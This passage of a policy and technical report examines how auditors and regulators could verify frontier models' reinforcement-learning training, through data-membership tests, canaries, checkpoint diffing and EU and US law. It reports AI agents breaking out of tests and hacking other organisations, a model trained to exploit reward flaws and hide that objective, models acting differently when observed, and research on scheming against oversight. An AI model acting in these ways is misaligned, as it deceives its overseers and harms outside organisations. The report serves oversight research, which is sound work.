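DIBA works best on prompts where training changed the model's success rate, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.94. On prompts that the model always solved both before and after training, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. This is consistent with the GRPO formula, in which equal rewards produce zero advantages. Most false alarms came from easy prompts that the developer hadn't used, but that the model solved more reliably because it had trained on other prompts.

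The classifier also has to match the reinforcement learning algorithm. A classifier trained on GRPO models did much worse on DAPO models, and vice versa. Differences in model size mattered less. Results were mixed when Liu and colleagues had only the text of the answers and estimated the probabilities with substitute models.

DIBA depends on checking answers, which seriously limits its use for safety training. Liu and colleagues write that it doesn't directly extend to training on subjective preferences, which would include many judgements about whether a refusal was appropriate. But it reached an AUC of about 0.7 for following precise instructions and for using tools, so it might work for safety rules that a program can check.

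### Larger training runs

Liu and colleagues' full training runs went through the prompts 60 times. DIBA did little better than guessing early in training and improved as the model learned the particular prompts. Commercial runs may repeat their prompts much less. Mellum 2's Thinking run, for example, used only about a tenth of its prompt set.

Other proposed tests don't need the earlier checkpoint. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question many times and count the character changes needed to turn one answer into another. Answers to training prompts tend to be more alike. The test needs only the text of the answers and had an average AUC of 0.70 across eight models. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) instead examine how removing key information from a question changes a model's activations.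 They report an AUC of up to 0.80, though each test set had only 30 training problems and 30 others.

In both projects, the training prompts for the publicly released models came from different sources than the unused prompts, so the tests may have partly detected the difference between sources. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) shows that a difference between two sets of prompts can produce a misleadingly high score on its own. A standard test distinguished coding examples from general questions with an AUC of 0.908, although the model had not trained on any of them.

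To avoid this problem, Zhang, Liu and Wei withheld random examples from the datasets for Olmo 3's post-training and trained their own 7-billion-parameter models on the rest. The reinforcement learning set had about 170,000 prompts. None of the 12 tests they tried on the resulting model, including the one based on similar answers, had an average AUC above 0.51 across mathematics, coding, instruction following and general questions. The researchers had chosen only training prompts that produced non-zero advantages, so a lack of learning signal can't explain the failure.

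They did not test DIBA. It uses more information than the 12 tests, but its signal also depends on how much the model learned from each prompt, so it would probably be less accurate on a run of this size. Until someone tests it on such a run, Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that an auditor can detect intensive training on a small set of prompts, but not that one can check the prompt list of a commercial model.

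### Markers planted in advance

An auditor who can plant a marker, called a canary, in data before training can later test whether the data was used, without relying on whatever traces the training happens to leave. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) presents such a test for checking companies that promise not to use customers' documents for reinforcement learning.

The auditor opens an ordinary customer account, uploads documents that contain a rare tag, and asks the model in the accompanying questions to insert an odd pattern, such as a string of 11 capital letters, if it sees the tag. The auditor then gives slightly better feedback when the pattern appears. If the company trains a reward model on these conversations, including the documents, the reward model learns to prefer the pattern whenever the tag is present. Reinforcement learning then passes some of this preference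 on to the chatbot.

After training, the auditor prepares two versions of each new document, one with the tag and one without. Both versions have the same question and the same beginning of the answer. For each pair, the auditor computes the difference in the log-probability that the model would write the pattern next, then averages these differences over all the pairs.

In the question-answering test, the tag made the pattern only about 8% more likely in relative terms. The reward model had a much stronger preference, but only about 17% of it carried over to the chatbot.

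Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. With 1% of the examples marked, the test detected 67% of the question-answering models trained on the documents and 60% of the meeting-summary models trained on them. It wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without them. The signal was weaker with 0.5% marked and almost disappeared with 0.1%. Planting random text in the documents, which would work only if the model memorised it, detected training on them no better than guessing.

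These error rates are too high to justify accusing a company based on this test alone. If one company in ten broke its promise, more than half of the companies flagged would be innocent. Chen and colleagues also set the threshold using 50 models that they knew hadn't trained on the documents. The auditor of a commercial chatbot has no such models, but could compare the planted tag with many random tags that nobody planted.

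Marked examples could feasibly make up 1% of a small dataset. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, on about 31,000 examples, so an auditor would have needed about 310 marked examples. But companies filter their data, and the 1% is measured after filtering. The test also uses token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. An auditor could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but this would cost more.

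### Could a regulator mark a safety dataset?

A regulator could use the same idea to check that a developer ran a safety training stage. The regulator would give the developer marked safety examples to mix into the training data, then test the finished model for the habit linked to the markers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the markers barely affected the quality of the answers.

However, prompts with tags wouldn't be enough. The habit comes from the reward, so the regulator would also need the grader to give a small bonus for it, and the developer normally runs the grader. A developer that knew about the bonus could train on the marked examples and skip the rest. The regulator could prevent this by running the grader itself and using markers that look like ordinary text, but it would then be taking part in the training rather than just checking it.

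Even then, a positive result would show only that the developer used some of the marked data, not the order of the training stages, the amount of training or its effect on the model's safety. A negative result would be even weaker evidence, because the test missed at least a third of the models that had trained on the marked data, and later training might erase the habit.

Markers seem more useful for data that a developer promises not to use. The owner of an alignment evaluation could tag some questions and have its scoring program slightly favour a harmless habit. If the developer trained on the questions with that program as the grader, the habit might show up in the model. This could help with the problem Anthropic described for Mythos Preview, where a good score means little if the model trained on the test. Nobody appears to have tried this, though, and a developer that wrote its own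 grader for the same questions would leave no such trace.

### The search for a hidden objective

Membership tests and markers require the auditor to know which data to look for. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem without that knowledge. For the test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it.

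The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of these flaws. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. They also trained it to keep this objective secret.

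Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | What the team used | Found the objective? | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Questions to the model and training data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

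Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features that often correspond to recognisable topics. Team 1's only researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and noticed a feature for flaws in reward models. The examples that activated this feature led the researcher directly to the invented documents, which were only one in 10,000 texts in the general training data the team had received.

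Team 3 wrote the beginnings of answers for the model, as if it were noting down what it shouldn't mention, and let it continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team good search terms for the training data. The team had found the documents slightly earlier, by luck, when it searched for an invented person's name. That probably wouldn't happen in a real audit.

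Team 4 had the kind of access most outsiders have, although a few assessors now work inside the companies. It noticed a lot of odd behaviour but identified fewer than 15% of the habits. It also couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model to show each habit directly. Examining the training data might have ruled that out.

The result is encouraging for auditors who can see the data, but the game was probably easier than a real case because the documents stated the flaws outright. In ordinary reinforcement learning, there may be no text that explains what the grader favours. OpenAI, for example, needed stored rollouts and their scores to trace the goblins in its models' output to a reward. In one respect the game was harder, because developers don't normally train a model to hide its objective. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background, so their times are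 weak evidence of which method is fastest.

The teams didn't need a complete training record to find the objective, so finding it didn't mean they could reconstruct the training. Their reinforcement learning data contained only the best-scoring quarter of the model's attempts and left out those in which the model had learned to resist hostile questioning.

### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor who has the checkpoints from before and after a training stage can compare them, which researchers call model diffing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this to 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The researchers ran both versions of each model on unrelated text and translated the average difference in their activations into words. An AI agent with access to these results identified the purpose of the fine-tuning much better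 than one that could only question the model.

These test models make the task look easier than it is because their developers trained them on a single topic. Normal post-training mixes many topics and would leave much weaker traces. Marks and colleagues tried a form of model diffing on the auditing game's model and found it ineffective, though they didn't investigate this thoroughly.

It can also be hard to tell whether a feature of the finished model came from fine-tuning, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. One remedy is to train a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that such controls showed that some apparent detections were false, and that no single method they tested could withstand every deliberate attempt to hide a change.

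Model diffing is therefore better for raising suspicions than for settling them. If the words that stand out are unrelated to the declared training, the auditor has a good reason to ask for the rollouts and rewards. Finding no such words is much less informative, especially if the developer had a motive to hide something.

### Does reinforcement learning have a signature in the weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's weights. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed practically the same during reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% during supervised fine-tuning. If this difference were reliable, an auditor could compare two checkpoints to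 tell which kind of training happened between them.

Rounding is part of the explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* explains that a weight in the common 16-bit format changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, but a typical reinforcement learning update is about 0.000003, so the 16-bit copy usually stays the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes can add up over many steps. Training entirely in 32-bit precision makes the pattern disappear. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found the pattern strong in the 16-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter model but weak in the 32-bit ones.

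The pattern also isn't unique to reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues saw it after supervised fine-tuning on selected answers the model had written, and they think the main cause is training on text close to what the model would already write. A developer could therefore produce the pattern without reinforcement learning, possibly just by fine-tuning with very small steps.

Reinforcement learning also does not always leave most weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) confirms that it changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but reports smaller differences for recent models. In one of these models, only 36.3% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning.

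The changes seem even less useful for identifying what a developer rewarded. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed had also changed in the first run, compared with 37% expected by chance. Yet *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that different reinforcement learning runs don't move the weights in a common direction, while supervised fine-tuning runs do. An auditor who found that nearly all the weights had changed during a supposedly light reinforcement learning stage should ask why. Finding that few had changed would be consistent with the developer's account but wouldn't confirm it.

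### Rewards and stages that no test can recover

Better tests could make it easier to detect that a developer used a certain dataset or rewarded something odd. But some facts about training can't be recovered from the model, however good the test is.

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so a grader that gives 10 points for a good answer and 5 for a bad one produces the same model as a grader that gives 1 and 0. More importantly, a rule that never affected a reward during training leaves no trace. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning but the model never wrote any, the finished model would be the same without the penalty. An auditor who wants a full list of the rewards therefore has to get the grader's code.

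A whole training stage can leave no trace in the same way. If a model already handles every safety prompt correctly, a safety stage may not change its weights. The weights would then be identical whether or not the stage took place, so testing the model can't prove that the developer skipped the stage.

A developer's claim that it never trained on something is hard to verify in practice because a small amount of such training may affect behaviour too little to measure. An error exposed Mythos Preview's chains of thought to Anthropic's reward code, and even with the weights and training records, Anthropic couldn't tell how much this had changed the model's reasoning. An outside auditor with only the finished model would have had little chance of discovering the error.

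## What the law lets a regulator demand in Europe and the United States

A regulator with the right powers can demand the code of the graders used to train a model, which no test of the finished model can recover. The European Union has had powers of roughly this kind since August 2026. American states rely more on what companies publish, although Illinois now requires outside audits. A White House agreement on auditors is voluntary. None of these regimes clearly requires developers to keep the rollouts, rewards and checkpoints that an auditor would need to check their account of a model's reinforcement learning.

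### What developers must write down in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation. *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, the documentation must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their models are in this group.

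Companies can follow a voluntary code to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form with a recommended length of 400 words for the description of the training process and 200 for the reasons behind design choices. The form's sample answer covers post-training in one sentence, which describes ten passes through a dataset of human preferences to align the model with human values and make it more useful. It does not mention a grader or reward.

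An accurate answer in that style could still omit most of what an auditor needs. If DeepSeek used all 400 words on the specialists behind DeepSeek-V4, each would get fewer than 40 words. The developer also describes what it meant to reward, which may differ from what the grader actually rewarded. For example, before OpenAI traced the goblins, it could truthfully have written that one of its rewards encouraged a nerdy style.

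Other parts of the *Model Documentation Form* have similar gaps:

- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can get the total computation used for training, to at least two significant figures. There is no separate figure for reinforcement learning. For a total of 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the form's own example, rounding alone could hide up to 5 × 10^23, which is more than GPT-3's entire training run.
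- A developer that fine-tuned a model already on the market has to name it. Specialists that never left the company, like DeepSeek's, would not be on the list.
- As evidence of authenticity, the developer can give a hash of the model's files or, for an online service, just a web address. The address does not show which weights are behind it, so it hardly supports an identity claim.

Under the code, a company that modifies someone else's model documents only its own changes. A company in Cognition's position could therefore complete the form without knowing how Kimi's developer trained the original.

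Companies that sign the code must keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale in the EU and protect it from "unintended alterations". This duty doesn't cover the training records behind the documentation, so a developer could delete every rollout the day after a run and still comply with this part of the code. The wording on alterations seems aimed at accidental changes. A published hash would also reveal deliberate changes, but the code doesn't require one.

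### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can ask for more than the form covers. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a company complies. The company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it.

Whether the AI Office can demand a grader's code or a sample of rollouts probably depends on which of the developer's duties it is checking. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a developer cites its safety training as one way it does this, the AI Office has a good argument that it needs to see how the grader scored the answers. The same request would be harder to justify if the office only wanted to learn how the company trains its models.

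If the answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access it can require may include the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, the ability to change the system's state during a test, and any access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, which should make it harder to train a later model on their tests.

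These powers over the finished model are strong, but it is less clear how much of its training they cover. The regulation does not mention training logs, graders, rewards or earlier checkpoints. The Commission could argue that a grader is source code and that employee-level access includes stored rollouts. A developer could reply that the Act gives access to a model, which does not include old rollouts. Nobody seems to have tested either argument. Even if the Commission won, it could not inspect records the developer had already deleted.

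It would also need people who can do the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This sensible precaution could count against some of the people with the most experience of developers' internal systems.

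The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 companies and dealt with safety and security as well as copyright and transparency.

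The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after AI agents from both companies had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, lists security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used among the topics. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal proceedings could reportedly open in December or January. There is no publicly known request for reinforcement learning records, and no publicly known evaluation under Article 92.

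The October cases may also settle whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during internal tests. Legal experts doubt that it does. If they are right, a developer might argue that the research exemption also covers specialists and graders that it used only in-house, even though they shaped the model it sells.

A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen points out that these fines also apply to companies that give false, incomplete or misleading answers or refuse access to a model. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

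### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly addresses catastrophic risks. As signed in September 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing those risks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither document has to describe reinforcement learning in any detail.

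The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This could make some voluntary promises about training enforceable. If a company's framework said that graders never see the chain of thought, and the company falsely reported that it had complied, California's attorney general could sue. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it probably would not have applied to OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidental grading errors.

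The law does not require an outside auditor to check these statements. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warns that without such a requirement the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems especially likely for reinforcement learning, because an outsider could rarely tell from a published framework that a statement about a reward was false.

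*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more positive. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies decide how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify what they say. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for training claims. An investigator could ask for each version of a company's safety graders if its framework committed it to keep them, but the state can check almost nothing in a framework that says "we train our models to refuse dangerous requests." Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluations and assessments.

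New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also has rules on access, how long to keep the audit results and what to publish. Developers must publish a risk framework, update it annually, and publish transparency reports for new or modified models.

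An audit of this kind could cover reinforcement learning, but probably only where the developer has made a commitment about it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a safety training stage before each release, an auditor has a reason to check the records to confirm that the stage took place. If the developer promises only that the model will pass certain safety tests, the auditor can check the test results without examining the training records.

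California has passed two more laws that could eventually settle such questions. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. These groups could require an auditor to sample rollouts and rerun graders whenever a developer relies on a claim about training. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors.

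### The White House accord

The main federal development is an agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed in September 2026. It is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether these work, and form a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The text leaves open whether to turn these steps into law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

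*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

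Because of the order of the deadlines, some auditors may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies will also write the standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without finding out what it rewarded. But if a company adopted a control that keeps chains of thought away from its graders, an auditor would have to inspect some of the graders' inputs to test it properly, and might catch errors like Anthropic's.

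### A duty to describe and a duty to prove

| Regime | Does it reach runs, graders and rewards? | Which records must exist? | Who can test them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In general terms in the documentation; possibly in detail on request | The documentation, for ten years under the code | The AI Office and its experts |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Only if the developer makes claims about them | Published frameworks and reports | No required outside auditor |
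| Illinois SB 315 | Probably where the developer has made a commitment | Frameworks, reports and audit results | An independent auditor every year |
| White House accord | Depends on the company's controls | None by law | An auditor that the company hires |

A developer can meet a duty to describe its training by writing an accurate paragraph, but a duty to prove that description would require evidence that could convince someone who doubts it. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to commit to the training record before release and keep enough of it for an auditor to replay some steps and regrade some rollouts.

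A law could limit the burden of keeping the record by requiring developers to keep all the rollouts, rewards and grader code but only some of the checkpoints, which take up most of the space.

Penalties for false statements can still cover small undeclared runs, which replay and data-centre monitoring can both miss. The AI Office could ask a company to state in writing that it did no undeclared training on a particular model. The company would then be liable if that statement were false, even about runs that no auditor knew of. If an engineer later reported such a run, the Commission would not need to reconstruct it step by step to show that the statement was false. The AI Office already has a reporting tool for whistleblowers. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

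The possibility of a fine can also make honest companies check their own training more carefully. EU fines cover negligence as well as intentional breaches, so a company that must answer a formal question about its graders has a good reason to scan its old training data first, as OpenAI eventually did.

The size of the penalty also affects whether a developer gains by lying. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion saves €5 million by skipping a safety stage, then tells the AI Office that the stage took place. The maximum fine is €600 million, so even a 1% chance of having to pay it is an expected loss of €6 million, which is more than the saving. A single $1 million penalty in California would be less than the saving even if the state were certain to find out. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, but the company would also risk its reputation and its access to the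 EU market.

Penalties for false statements are a weaker threat if nobody can show that a statement was false. Investigators might learn from logs, messages and former employees that a whole training stage never happened, but a subtle change to a reward could leave little evidence once the rollouts are gone. Penalties without a duty to keep training records can even make false statements harder to detect, because a cautious company may publish vaguer descriptions and delete its logs sooner.

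## METR at Anthropic and other assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work in their offices, read internal records and question staff. The assessors work under agreements with the companies and have no legal powers. But they can use whatever records exist, even if nobody prepared the training run for an audit, and they can ask an engineer about a stage that the records don't explain. How much the public learns depends on what the assessors are allowed to see and publish.

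### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, probably has the deepest access of any outside assessor. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

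According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can make them remove information in predefined categories, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). With that kind of access, METR could read rollouts, inspect graders, ask which checkpoints led to a product, and check the hash of the served weights against the record.

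METR's first results under the new terms address a different question, which is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR freely states its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

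An assessment of reinforcement learning would probably lose much of its evidence in the same way, because competitors would learn a lot from a company's tasks, graders and amount of training. Readers might see METR's opinion that a safety stage took place as described, but few of the rollouts and rewards it was based on.

METR's opinion would still be worth having, because its evaluators can compare public statements with private ones. Brinsa (2026) describes an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, but it called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate but sounded more certain than the private wording. Descriptions of safety training could easily have the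 same problem, and an outsider who saw only the public version could not tell.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A review based on one document

METR had much less material when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. They describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They published it five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but they had started under older terms, which let Anthropic redact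 any part of the review or block it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

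The reviewers read what Anthropic had written about its training data, environments and graders, but did not examine the originals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about four pages to whether the training process might have gone wrong, and argues that the process is "somewhat unlikely" to have given the models an unknown, pervasive misalignment. METR's criticism is valuable because a careful reader can judge whether such an argument supports its conclusion. But if Anthropic had forgotten a training run or misunderstood one of its own graders, the reviewers would have had little chance of finding out.

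METR had more to draw on when it reviewed an earlier risk report in October 2025. It received internal documents and written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees, and saw an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such drafts could be especially useful to an auditor of training, because the people who know the system best have already identified the weak points.

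### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its sample contract treated results obtained with unreleased models as confidential. In November 2026, OpenAI announced new agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under these agreements, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

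*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms. The table combines them with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Evidence about training |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints and rollouts, and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether training encouraged this | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and talks with researchers |
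| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through the models' internal activity | Model internals |

METR's agreement comes closest to an audit of reinforcement learning. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. If it finds rollouts in which the model cheated, it can examine later checkpoints to see whether the cheating became more common. To explain why the model learned to cheat, METR would also need the graders and rewards. The description of its access doesn't mention either, though OpenAI says assessors can get source code and training data if an evaluation needs them.

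Another advantage of stored rollouts is that an assessor's presence can't affect them, because the model wrote them months earlier. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and answer AI company employees more cautiously.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI testing the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight. The concern has some empirical basis, because earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on.

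This is a claim that something is absent, so it is much easier to refute than to confirm. A single environment that rewarded sabotage would refute it. If the team finds none in the selected checkpoints and relevant data, the claim becomes more plausible, but someone at OpenAI decided which data were relevant.

Transluce works under tighter limits. It has six weeks from early December, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would be a serious gap if OpenAI, like DeepSeek, did much of its reinforcement learning on specialist models that it never released. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee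 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will at least see them.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work. He welcomes the four agreements but points out that they give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Even so, access during development lets assessors examine things they can't examine in tests just before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites this year's incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Such tests also can't catch a faulty reward in an early stage if later training hides its effects.

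### What the developers themselves had missed

Assessors inside a company can learn little from records the company has lost track of, and the two companies have not always known what their training involved. For example, both mistakenly let graders see chains of thought.

Redwood Research warns that such mistakes may affect later models. Developers may use an affected model's reasoning to begin training the next one, which could then inherit a habit of leaving things out. Such mistakes are also hard to notice from a model's behaviour, because training generally pushes models to look good. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic relied little on chains of thought in its arguments about risk, and that these incidents don't represent the company's safety work as a whole.

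An assessor could have found the more common errors by reading a modest number of grader inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected example, the assessor would have to read 36 random inputs for an error as common as Mythos Preview's (8%), 199 for one like GPT-5.4 Thinking's (1.5%), and about 30,000 for one like the rarer error in Opus 4.6 (0.01%). These figures assume that the assessor recognises the error and that the sample covers every grader.

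The second assumption may be harder to meet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts this summer, looking for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered those transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

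The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan picked out and found no further incidents as serious as the four. Those four incidents were failures in tests rather than in rewards, but the way Anthropic found the fourth is encouraging for audits, because a company that has to collect its records for an outsider may discover gaps before the outsider has read anything.

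A team of six, each reading 100 transcripts a day for 250 days a year, would need about 61 years to read 9.2 million. Assessors therefore have to let AI models do most of the reading. If they use the developer's own model, it may share the blind spots of the models whose transcripts it reads. Transluce's agreement lets it use some of its own tools at OpenAI, which could reduce this problem.

Training environments can also escape close attention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that after the incidents, the company paused its riskier environments for several weeks and added a program to monitor for misbehaviour. Its engineers had to design the program so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it. Most of the training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand. An assessor could reasonably ask how many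 environments had never been reviewed by hand before the pause, and which released models had trained in them.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company evaluates environments, monitors training data and tests that monitoring. An embedded assessor could repeat some of these checks on a random sample and see whether the results match Anthropic's. This would take far less time than designing a new audit, and a mismatch would also give reason to question the company's other checks.

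### Interviews and whistleblowers

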